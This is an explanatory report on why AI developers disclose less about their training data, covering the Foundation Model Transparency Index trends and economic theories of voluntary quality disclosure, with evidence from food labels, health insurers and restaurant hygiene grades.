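# Why AI developers disclose less about their training data, and what would reverse it

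## What do AI developers disclose about training data, and who uses it?

Training data is the material used to build an AI model, including web pages, books, software code, licensed archives, users' conversations, examples that people are paid to write, and text generated by other models. Much of what a model can do, and many of its mistakes, come from this data. Developers used to describe it fairly openly. *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), an analysis by the European advocacy group Open Future, notes that OpenAI published the composition of the training data for GPT-3, the model that led to ChatGPT, but nothing comparable for GPT-4. "Disclosure" can mean anything from one sentence about the public internet to a download of every file.

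### How developers train a model, and on what

A language model learns in stages, and each stage uses different data. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Few companies publish how much data they use, so the clearest figures come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US nonprofit that releases everything. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 gathered about 9.3 trillion tokens from web pages, scientific PDFs, code, maths problems and encyclopedias, and built a pre-training mix of 5.9 trillion from them. A shorter second round, called mid-training, used 100 billion tokens of harder material such as maths and science. A third round used about 50 billion tokens, including many long documents, to teach the model to keep track of information over long inputs.

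Developers change the raw data substantially before training a model on it. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on an earlier Ai2 model, lists the steps as filtering by language, quality and content, removing duplicates, mixing the sources, and splitting the result into tokens. Two developers could start from the same copy of the web and end up with quite different training data, so a list of sources gives researchers only a partial description of what a model was trained on.

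Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant by training it to imitate example conversations. Fine-tuning datasets are tiny compared with pre-training datasets. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes one with 200,000 conversations: 100,000 synthetic chats, 50,000 multiple-choice science questions, and 50,000 software tasks built around problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. It totals at most 257 million tokens, less than a twenty-thousandth of Olmo 3's pre-training mix. Yet fine-tuning data directly affects how a model answers people, so a disclosure that ranks data by volume would miss some of the most important material. Many developers also add preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one.

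In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well. The data is mostly prompts, plus some way of scoring the attempts, such as the known answer to a maths problem, a test that code must pass, or a person's judgement. Much of this data fits awkwardly into any disclosure form designed for books and web pages.

The source of training data is a separate matter from the training stage that uses it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports nearly every possible source in its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026). The company used public datasets, pages collected by its own crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages), commercially licensed material, and private datasets from other third parties. It also used chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it, data derived from its employees' use of internal models,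 synthetic data (some of it from Anthropic models that are not on the market), and physical texts it had acquired.

### The documents that carry the information

Two proposals from 2018 set the pattern for documenting training data, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru worked on both. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its properties and test results. Its datasheet is a long set of questions for the makers of a dataset. The questions cover who paid for the dataset, what it contains, what is missing, how it was collected and cleaned, and how much the crowdworkers earned. They also cover whether the people in the dataset know they are in it, whether they consented, and whether they can withdraw. Gebru and her co-authors worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, because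 they wanted to make creators think as well as inform users. They were explicit that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

The model card is a shorter document about the finished model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed one or two pages in nine sections, including intended uses, test results for different groups of people, and training data. They accepted that the training data might be proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, and in that case asked only for basic details, such as how the data was distributed over groups. One of their two sample cards, for a tool that detects toxic comments, labels its training data "proprietary" and describes it in a couple of sentences. A developer that writes very little in this section today can therefore point to the original template.

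Three other kinds of document now matter more for the largest models. Technical reports are research papers in which developers explain how they built a model. System cards are long reports that focus on safety tests and capabilities. Legal summaries are chiefly the public summary required by Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act and the high-level summary required by California's AB 2013. Each year, researchers led from Stanford score major developers out of 100 on what they disclose, in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

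Ordinary users rarely see these disclosures. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Only 29% of the end-users knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73% of the builders and 68% of the policymakers. The figures for model cards were almost the same.

### A ladder of disclosure

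A company can disclose information about its training data at any of six levels, each revealing more than the last. To illustrate them, suppose a company releases a language model called Heron (the model and its numbers are invented).

| Rung | What the company makes public about Heron |
|---|---|
| Broad categories | Heron learned from public web pages, code, licensed books and news, users' chats and synthetic text. |
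| Named datasets | The web pages come from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and from the company's own crawler. The news comes from two newspapers, which the company names. |
| Crawled domains and dates | The crawler ran from January 2024 to March 2026. A file lists the 10,000 domains that supplied the most text. |
| Proportions and filtering | Web pages make up 61% of the tokens, code 18%, books and news 12%, synthetic text 7% and chats 2%. Quality filters threw out nine-tenths of the crawl. |
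| Searchable list of works | A novelist types in a title or a web address and learns whether Heron's training data includes it. |
| Access to the data | Approved researchers, or anyone at all, can inspect or download the files. |

The ladder is a simplification, because developers can skip rungs. For example, a company might publish exact percentages without naming a single dataset. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates documentation, which describes the data, from access, which lets an outsider check something against the data itself. The first four rungs are documentation and the last two are access, a sharper break than the table suggests. Shen and her co-authors also note that a developer on any rung could add information about its supply chain, such as its contracts with data vendors, whether people consented, and what the workers who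 labelled the data earned.

Recent documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the biggest commercial developers, stay on the lower rungs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is on the bottom rung. It runs to more than 200 pages but covers the make-up of the training data in one paragraph, as a "proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic's EU summary for Opus 5 is somewhat higher. It names Common Crawl and gives the crawling period, March 2024 to July 2026, but it describes types of site, such as technical documentation and maths sites, instead of listing domains, and adds that the addresses include .com, .org and .net. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* is similarly general about video, which it describes as more than a million hours of "publicly available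 multi-domain audiovisual content".

Only smaller, more open projects publish the proportions of their training data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on a model for maths and web search, gives the mid-training mix to a hundredth of a percent. The share of knowledge data, for example, rises from 10.50% to 14.23% as the training documents get longer. Developers rarely publish a searchable list of what they train on, but the European Parliament has called for them to itemise every copyrighted work, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026).

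Ai2 ranks at the top for disclosure because it lets anyone download every dataset behind Olmo 3. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses this kind of openness to trace a model's answers back to its training text. Developers of "open-weight" models let anyone download the trained parameters, but most document their pre-training data only in part or not at all (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). A freely downloadable model can therefore still rank at the bottom for disclosure.

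### Three legal terms

Copyright gives the creator of a work control over copying it as soon as it is created, without registration. Any large collection of web pages, books or images will therefore contain a great deal of protected work. Enforcement is mostly up to the owners, who must first find out that somebody used their work.

Fair use is a defence in US law that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. Shen and colleagues write that how fair use applies to generative models is still debated, and that disclosure alone would not protect creators if training counts as fair use.

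Information is a trade secret if it has economic value because it is not generally known and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Open Future argues that datasets anyone can download from public sites are hardly secret, and that a summary of secret data is not automatically secret. The argument is weaker for how a developer selects and weights public sources, which outsiders may well not know.

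### Who needs which rung

A novelist needs at least the searchable list to find out whether her book is in the data. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their datasets include copyrighted material, but Shen and colleagues consider such statements too vague to be useful to creators. Copyright is automatic, so nearly every developer that trains on the web would have to give the same answer. A news publisher needs less detail. It could use a list of crawled domains with dates to work out whether the crawler had visited its site, and whether the visit came after the publisher had opted out.

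People whose personal data may be in the training data also differ in how much detail they need. Someone who just wants to avoid products built on personal data needs only the least detailed kind of disclosure, one honest sentence. To learn whether their own name or likeness was included, they would need to search the data, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to allow this. Other people fall in between, such as Open Future's example of people who use a social media or email service and want to know whether the company behind it trains on their material. EU law gives people rights to see and erase personal data about them, but those rights are hard to use against a company if you don't know it has your data.

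The argument that business customers need disclosure is mostly about liability. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) argue that a company using AI to screen job applicants cannot judge its legal exposure without knowing something about the training data, and that financial firms face a compliance problem for the same reason. Both are lawyers at a nonprofit that filed a brief defending AB 2013, and they give no evidence that customers actually ask for this information. If they are right, such customers would mainly need named datasets and licensing terms.

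Researchers often need more access to the data. They worry, for example, that test questions may appear in a model's training data, in which case its score partly measures memory. A description of the filtering gives some reassurance, but checking for a particular question requires searching the data. To judge whether the data represents a population fairly, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole set. The strongest example in favour of full access is the discovery of child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. Whitmer and Rashkovich stress that outside researchers could find it only because they were able to look inside the dataset.

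Regulators also need to check whether a disclosure is true. Prompting the finished model is of limited help, because a model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it, and its answers cannot show whether the people in the data gave consent. For many checks, regulators would need the data itself, even if the public sees only a summary. In a survey by Smith and colleagues, policymakers rated training-data information as more important than users or builders did, and all three groups reported a large gap between its importance and its availability. The size of that gap is uncertain because the availability figures exclude 112 of the 400 respondents, who could not say whether their AI tool came with such information.

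Competitors read disclosures too. They are probably most interested in the proportions of the data mix and how the data was filtered, since these come closest to a recipe. More benignly, Open Future suggests that start-ups could use a list of sources to learn where to license good data. Developers may also want to know whether a rival has broken their terms of use. OpenAI, for one, forbids customers to use its models' output to build competing models. Information about how a rival collected its data could reveal a breach, though a developer may also be able to detect one by watermarking its models' output. Rivals and rightsholders don't always need the same information. A novelist can't learn from percentages whether her book was used. A search tool would show her and give away much less about the mix, although Shen and colleagues caution that even this kind of access is costly and may expose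 parts of a developer's training process.

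## Has disclosure about training data really fallen?

Disclosure about training data has fallen at the developers that once published the most. OpenAI and Meta used to name their datasets and give the share of each, but they had stopped by the time the Foundation Model Transparency Index began in October 2023. The Index is better-known but weaker evidence of a decline. Its average score fell from 58 to 41 out of 100 in 2025, but about two-thirds of that drop came from a change in which companies the researchers scored, and the questions changed as well. The researchers have never found much disclosure about training data specifically.

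### The dataset tables that disappeared

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, listed the model's training data in a small table. A filtered version of Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix. WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, supplied 22%, two sets of books called Books1 and Books2 supplied 8% each, and Wikipedia supplied 3%. The table also gave the number of tokens in each dataset and how many times training went through it. OpenAI gave extra weight to the sources it thought were better, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text. But the paper described Books1 and Books2 only as book collections from the internet, so outsiders had to guess what was in them.

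Three years later, OpenAI's roughly hundred-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's data sources only as publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from third parties. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not explaining how it had built the dataset. It had moved from naming datasets and giving their proportions to the bottom rung of the ladder of disclosure.

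Meta cut its disclosure in much the same way within five months. In February 2023, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues) listed seven sources with percentages, from Common Crawl at 67% down to the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange at 2%, and explained how each was filtered. It named Books3, a collection of books that authors later cited in copyright suits against Meta. In July, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues) described the data as a "new mix" of publicly available data instead of listing the sources. It still reported the total (2 trillion tokens) and the split by language, and it said that none of the data came from Meta's own products.

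The decline at Meta was not steady after that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes at length how Meta removed duplicates and poor-quality pages. It also gives the mix by subject: roughly half general knowledge, a quarter maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. But it leaves out where the web text came from, which makes it of little use to a novelist or a news publisher. In 2025, Meta released Llama 4 without any technical report, as the Index's researchers noted in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

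Google's documents follow a similar pattern. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) gave percentages for six kinds of source. A year later, the *PaLM 2 Technical Report* listed five kinds with no percentages.

OpenAI, Meta and Google are a small sample, and a biased one, because the later documents of companies picked for having once published a table can hardly look better. Ai2 is an obvious exception. Still, this comparison is the strongest evidence that disclosure has fallen, because the three companies have built some of the most widely used models and their documents can be compared side by side without a scoring system.

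### How the Index works

The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about a company's flagship model. Roughly a third cover "upstream" matters: the data, the people who label it, and the computing power used to build the model. The rest cover the model itself and what happens after release. Only public information counts. Two researchers score every answer separately and settle their disagreements, and then the company can contest the result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions.

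The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The method of gathering information changed each time, which greatly affects how the scores should be interpreted.

In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for whatever ten companies had published. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to report on them, and 14 did. These reports, which the researchers then published, could include previously unpublished information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that this new information added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44, so most of the apparent surge in openness came from answers that companies gave because the researchers asked. Getting this information published was an achievement, but it is weak evidence of what companies disclose without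 being asked.

The gains were also uneven. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that sells mainly to businesses, rose from 25 to 75 and published the first model card for its model in the process, while OpenAI rose by one point. Scores on data labour, the work of people who write or label training examples, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies stated that they used no outside labour. Developers that did not say this scored 36%.

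### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The 2025 edition had new questions, different companies and fewer company-written reports. Any of these could lower the average even if no company became more secretive.

The change in which companies were scored is the easiest to check, because nine companies have scores for both years. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's 2025 score as both 43 and 46, and Meta's as both 28 and 31. Only 46 and 31 reproduce their published average of 40.69.

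| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
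| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

For these nine, the average fell by 6 points, not 17. The other 11 or so come from changes in which companies the Index covers. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, and they included that year's top scorer, the group behind the open coding model StarCoder, with 85. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The Index team had good reasons to add them, since a 2025 survey of major developers would look odd without DeepSeek and xAI. But their low scores aren't evidence that anyone's disclosure fell, because the Index has no earlier scores for them.

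Fewer companies also took part. The researchers contacted 19 developers in 2024 and 23 in 2025, and the share that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the results page of Stanford CRFM, which runs the Index (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The team compiled reports itself for six important companies that sent nothing, using an AI agent to help with the search.

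This probably lowered the scores. The company-written reports averaged 54 points and the team's own averaged 25, partly because only a company can reveal something it has never published. But some of the gap reflects real differences in openness. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable model weights or terms of use, so writing a report should make no difference. Companies that wrote reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points out of six against 3.5 for the others.

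Seven companies wrote their own reports in both years. Their average score fell only slightly, from 56 to 54, but that average depends heavily on IBM and Writer. The other five all scored lower in the second year, and the typical company in the table fell by about 6 points. The evidence doesn't support the claim that the industry became 17 points more secretive in a year.

Even the 6 points are hard to interpret, because the indicators changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. They deliberately made some points harder to earn. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each type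 instead of all of them, and they can often earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information or that a contract forbids them to share it.

Wan and colleagues compared companies' old and new answers on similar points and gave examples, though a cleaner test would score the 2024 models again under the 2025 rules. Some of the examples clearly show companies withholding information they used to disclose. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions. Meta had said how many chips it used to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. Mistral's 37-point drop, however, partly reflects a change of product, since anyone could download its 2024 flagship model but not its 2025 one.

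Some of the fall is real, and it is concentrated in a few companies. The scores also partly reflect effort. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies that put more work into the process score considerably higher, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the sample answers the team had sent out. The researchers disclose that Stanford's AI institute has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these had no effect on the scores. The company reports are public, so readers can check the scoring.

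### What happened to the data scores

Training data was one of the weakest areas in every edition. Developers scored 20% on the ten data indicators in the 2023 edition and 34% on the same ten in 2024. Only one developer, the StarCoder group, earned points in 2024 for disclosing who created its data, the data's copyright status and licences, and any personal information the data contained.

In 2025 the researchers split most of this material into two areas. "Data acquisition" has 12 indicators on where the data came from, and companies averaged 31%. "Data properties" has five, on the amount of data, its languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can access or recreate it. Companies averaged 15% on these, the lowest of any area, and eight of the 13 scored zero. Without IBM, which earned every available point, the averages drop to 25% and about 8%.

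The scores of 31% and 15% in 2025, against 34% in 2024, don't show that disclosure about data fell, because the questions are too different. The 2025 list has no indicator on copyright status, data licences or personal information, on which nearly every developer failed in 2024. Changes in the sample also make the two years harder to compare. Three developers earned six or more of the ten data points in 2024, and two of them, the StarCoder group and the German company Aleph Alpha, were not in the 2025 sample.

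The scoring also became quite strict. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Claude 4 earned three of the 12 points for data acquisition and none of the five for data properties. Anthropic got credit for listing the kinds of data it used, for naming its crawler and explaining how websites can block it, and for how it tells users that it may train on their chats. It did not get the point for data processing methods because its system card said these included "deduplication and classification", and the scorers ruled that the word "including" left open whether there were others. That ruling was reasonable, but scorers might have awarded the point in a more lenient year.

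A few items do allow a fairer comparison. One is the size of the training data, which AI21 Labs reported as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but did not disclose in 2025. Yet AI21 also earned 11 of the 12 acquisition points in 2025, so it disclosed a lot about where its data came from. Meta lost a point on disclosure of the instructions it gives to people who write training examples. Mistral had earned 15 upstream points in 2024, across data, labour and computing, and kept none of them. By contrast, IBM was the only company to name its licensed data sources and the only one to let outsiders, such as auditors, see the data.

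The average score for data access gives the best like-for-like comparison, because the 2023 and 2024 editions used identical indicators for it. It fell from 20% to 7% in a year when every other area improved. Bommasani and colleagues link the fall to legal risk. The result is suggestive but fragile, because the companies changed between editions and so few points were scored in 2023 that losing one or two developers could produce most of the drop.

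The comparable data indicators therefore show several companies withdrawing information and at least one adding a lot. They are too few to give a trustworthy average, and they start too late to capture the biggest changes, because OpenAI and Meta had dropped their dataset tables before the first edition came out. GPT-3's table would probably have earned the point for data size and perhaps one or two more. In 2025, the Index scored OpenAI on o3, which earned one of the 17 points for acquisition and properties.

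### The newest evidence

The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the Index's website, and nobody has yet used the Index to measure today's most important models. Two publications from 2026 repeat that edition's results and could be mistaken for newer measurements. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the same study, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual survey of the field, repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025.

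The documents for those models suggest that voluntary disclosure has stayed about the same. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 described the training data as a "proprietary mix" of a few broad categories. Its 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses the same phrase and is no more specific.

The legally required summaries contain somewhat more. When the Index team asked about the largest public datasets behind Claude 4, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary. In its 2026 EU summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic named one such dataset, Common Crawl. The two answers concern different models, so they don't strictly conflict. But OpenAI and Meta had both listed Common Crawl in their dataset tables years earlier, and it is hard to see what Anthropic was protecting by leaving it out.

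## Why does economic theory expect firms to disclose voluntarily?

Economists have a well-known argument that firms will disclose product quality even if no law requires it. Buyers who see no information will suspect that the seller has something to hide, so every firm except the worst does better by disclosing. If this held for AI, a developer with carefully licensed training data would name its sources, and customers would think less of a rival that mentioned only a "proprietary mix". Researchers who have tested the argument in other markets, including restaurants, salad dressing and health insurance, usually find that better firms are more likely to disclose, but that many others stay silent without buyers penalizing them.

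### How silence unravels

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published the argument in 1981. In their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) trace the term "unraveling" to a 1978 paper by Kip Viscusi, who gave an example from the labour market.

Suppose that many firms sell similar products, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers will pay $1 for each point of quality. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free. Buyers know the spread but don't know any one firm's quality. If every firm stays silent, buyers will pay $50, the value of an average product. A firm with a quality of 80 could earn $30 more on each sale by proving its quality, so it publishes its test results, and so does every other firm above 50. Buyers can now work out that the silent firms are all below 50, and they will pay those firms only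 $25. A firm at 40 did better by staying silent when buyers paid silent firms $50, but now it gains $15 on each sale by disclosing.

| Round | Quality of the silent firms | What buyers pay a silent firm | Firms that disclose next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | $50 | Above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | $25 | 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | $12.50 | 12.5 to 25 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | $6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 |

After seven rounds, only firms with a quality below 0.8 are still silent. In the end, only a firm with a quality of 0 has no reason to disclose, so buyers know that any silent firm has a quality of 0.

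The rounds only illustrate the logic, and firms and buyers who reason it through could reach the final outcome immediately. Suppose that firms below some disclosure threshold *t* stay silent. Buyers will pay them *t*/2, their average quality. But if *t* is above zero, a firm just below it could get almost *t* by disclosing, which is more than *t*/2, so the threshold can't last. The argument also holds when quality isn't evenly spread, because the best firm in any group of varying quality is above the group's average and gains by disclosing.

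Firms as a group gain nothing from disclosure. The average price is $50 whether every firm discloses or none does, so the better half of firms gains what the worse half loses. A firm at 30 would much prefer that nobody disclosed, but once the others have, it has to disclose too or accept an even lower price.

Grossman and Milgrom both showed that even a monopolist would disclose, because its customers would otherwise assume the worst (Jin, 2005, *Competition and disclosure incentives*). (Jin also co-wrote the 2010 review and several of the best-known tests of the theory, so this literature depends quite heavily on one economist.) If the argument is right, a law forcing firms to disclose wastes money, since buyers would get the information anyway.

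### What the argument assumes

Dranove and Jin list most of the assumptions behind unraveling and describe many of them as strong. If any one of these assumptions fails, firms may be able to stay silent.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Disclosure is free. | Weaker firms keep quiet to save the cost. |
| Disclosures are truthful, and buyers can check them. | Bad firms make the same claims as good ones. |
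| The firm knows its own quality, and buyers know that it does. | Buyers may think a silent firm simply has no information. |
| Quality is a single scale, and all buyers rank products the same way. | News that attracts some buyers puts others off. |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality. | A good firm gains nothing by proving that it is good. |
| Buyers notice the disclosure and understand it. | A good firm's disclosure has little effect on its sales. |
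| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. | Weak firms get a better price than they deserve. |
| Buyers know the range of quality in the market. | One firm's disclosure may make the whole industry look worse. |
| Firms don't react strategically to each other. | Disclosure may start a price war that costs firms more than they gain. |

Cigarettes are the classic example of how one firm's disclosure can make a whole industry look worse. A company whose cigarettes are less harmful than its rivals' could advertise the fact, but doing so would remind smokers that all cigarettes are harmful and might lose the company more sales than it gained. A developer with fairly clean training data could face the same problem if announcing this led customers to ask where every developer's data comes from, including its own.

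Training data is also hard to rank from best to worst. A large collection of recent books might make a model more knowledgeable, which a customer would want, but also expose that customer to legal risk. And outsiders can rarely check a developer's description against the data, which seriously weakens the argument because it depends on firms being able to prove what they disclose.

Certification can mislead customers when the certifier does little checking. Dranove and Jin describe Benjamin Edelman's 2006 finding that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified sites as trustworthy, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman attributed this to TRUSTe giving out seals without much verification. In that market, a customer who assumed the worst about sites without a seal would have been wrong.

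### Better firms usually disclose first

Salad dressing is close to an ideal test of the theory because nutrition labels are cheap and believable. Food companies could choose whether to use them until the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act took effect. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined label information with supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Before the law took effect, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, so unraveling had clearly begun.

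The later steps had not happened. Fat content still varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, so makers of moderately fatty ones had missed the chance to distinguish themselves from the fattiest. When labels became mandatory, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales, which shouldn't happen if shoppers had already assumed the worst about any unlabelled bottle. The test isn't perfect, since some people like full-fat dressing and a label may remind shoppers about fat as much as inform them. But cost doesn't explain the missing labels well, and Mathios concludes that mandatory labels can matter even where firms have a cheap and credible way to disclose.

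Many American health insurers also chose not to disclose their quality. Jin studied health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which generally pay only for care from doctors in their own network. Patients find it very hard to judge the medical quality of such a plan, so good plans should be keen to prove it. From 1991, HMOs could apply to a nonprofit, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which sent doctors to inspect them and published the results, including rejections. By the end of 1998, only 36% of HMOs had applied, though these were mostly the larger ones and covered 69% of all HMO patients. The committee later added a scheme that published standard statistics, such as how many women had been screened for breast cancer, and about 30% of plans took part each year from 1996 to 1998.

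Plans that published these statistics had higher quality on average than plans that didn't. But Dranove and Jin report that the two groups overlapped, so a patient who assumed every plan that didn't publish was terrible would have been wrong about some of them.

Cost is part of the reason firms don't disclose. An inspection cost HMOs $10,000, plus $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. Similarly, eBay sellers with professional software for posting photos post far more of them. However, taking part in the statistics scheme was free, and some HMOs did most of the work by submitting their data, then told the committee not to publish it.

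### Why the chain stops early

One explanation is that people are too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game, without many of the complications of real markets. A sender with private information could reveal it or say nothing, and a receiver then had to decide how to act. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

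Jin and colleagues also asked players what they believed. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected trusting receivers withheld more. So senders understood the game and withheld information because they correctly expected silence to work.

In the simple model of firms spread evenly from 0 to 100, naive buyers can explain why the weaker firms stay silent, but not why nearly all firms would. Assume the price is the average of what all buyers would pay. If a quarter of buyers naively value any silent firm at $50 and the rest work out the true average, unraveling stops at a quality of 20. The silent firms are worth $10 on average, but they sell for a quarter of $50 plus three-quarters of $10, which is $20, so a firm at exactly 20 gains nothing by disclosing. Four-fifths of firms still disclose, and even if every buyer were naive, the better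 half would.

The feedback in the laboratory may also matter for AI. Someone who gets sick after eating at a restaurant with no hygiene grade has a reason to be more suspicious of missing grades. A company that buys access to a model may never find out what was in the training data, so it has few chances to learn that it should have been more suspicious.

Los Angeles restaurants are a real-world case of customers misreading silence. Before 1998, restaurants rarely showed customers their inspection results, although the magazine Choices reported that a quarter of them had hygiene equivalent to an A grade. In January 1998, county inspectors started giving each restaurant a standard card with a letter grade. Some cities made restaurants display the card in the window, while others left it up to the owner. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used this difference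 to compare mandatory and voluntary disclosure at 13,544 restaurants.

Hygiene scores, which are out of 100, rose by 4.40 points where display was mandatory and by 3.25 where it was voluntary. Owners seem to have cleaned up almost as much when they could have hidden a bad grade, which appears to support the theory. The revenue figures support it less. An A grade raised a restaurant's revenue by 5.7% under mandatory display but only 3.3% under voluntary display, and in the voluntary cities Jin and Leslie couldn't detect any difference between the revenue effects of an A, a B and a C. They explain that news reports had emphasised the mandatory rule, so diners who saw no card assumed that inspectors hadn't visited yet. A restaurant with a B could therefore choose not to display its card and pass for an A.

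Jin and Leslie warn against treating their results as strong evidence for or against unraveling. Most cities without a display rule adopted one within a year, so owners had a reason to prepare for mandatory display. The data, which covered inspections, revenue and hospital admissions, also don't show how many owners posted their cards when display was voluntary.

A later replication weakens the case further. Jin and Leslie had also found that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the result didn't hold. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, and illness was already falling from that peak. Applying the original method to neighbouring counties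 that never changed their grading produces the same "effect".

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the hygiene scores or revenue. But the hospital result was important evidence that the higher scores came from cleaner kitchens and not just more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie had noticed that suspiciously many restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A, under both voluntary and mandatory disclosure. Some of the similarity between voluntary and mandatory cities may therefore come from inspectors being equally lenient in both.

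Maricopa County in Arizona is a better test of whether restaurants disclose, because it adopted voluntary grades in 2011 and researchers could see which restaurants posted them. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a grade appearing online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, as the theory predicts. But among restaurants with an A, the better ones disclosed less than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is "countersignaling", in which a restaurant shows confidence by not trying to prove itself.

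Countersignaling is a weaker explanation for the silence of famous AI developers, because it only works if customers already have other reasons to think well of the firm. Diners know something about a good restaurant from its reputation and its dining room. Customers of an AI company may know that its model is excellent, but this tells them very little about whether the company paid for the books it trained on.

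Disclosure can also attract unprofitable customers. A health plan with excellent care for heart disease may not want to advertise it, because people with heart disease are expensive to insure. Jung (2010), in *Incentives for voluntary disclosure of quality information in HMO markets*, argues that this gives insurers a reason to withhold favorable quality information, and finds that unraveling among HMOs was important but incomplete. Disclosing good training data could similarly help rivals and copyright lawyers.

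More competition doesn't reliably increase disclosure. In the simplest version of the theory, the number of rivals doesn't affect whether a firm discloses, but Jin found that it did among HMOs. The earliest disclosures came in the most competitive areas, but by the end of 1998 a smaller proportion of plans disclosed in areas with more HMOs. She suggests that a few plans used disclosure to stand out from their rivals, and the others then had less reason to copy them. If AI works similarly, new developers entering the market could lower the average level of disclosure.

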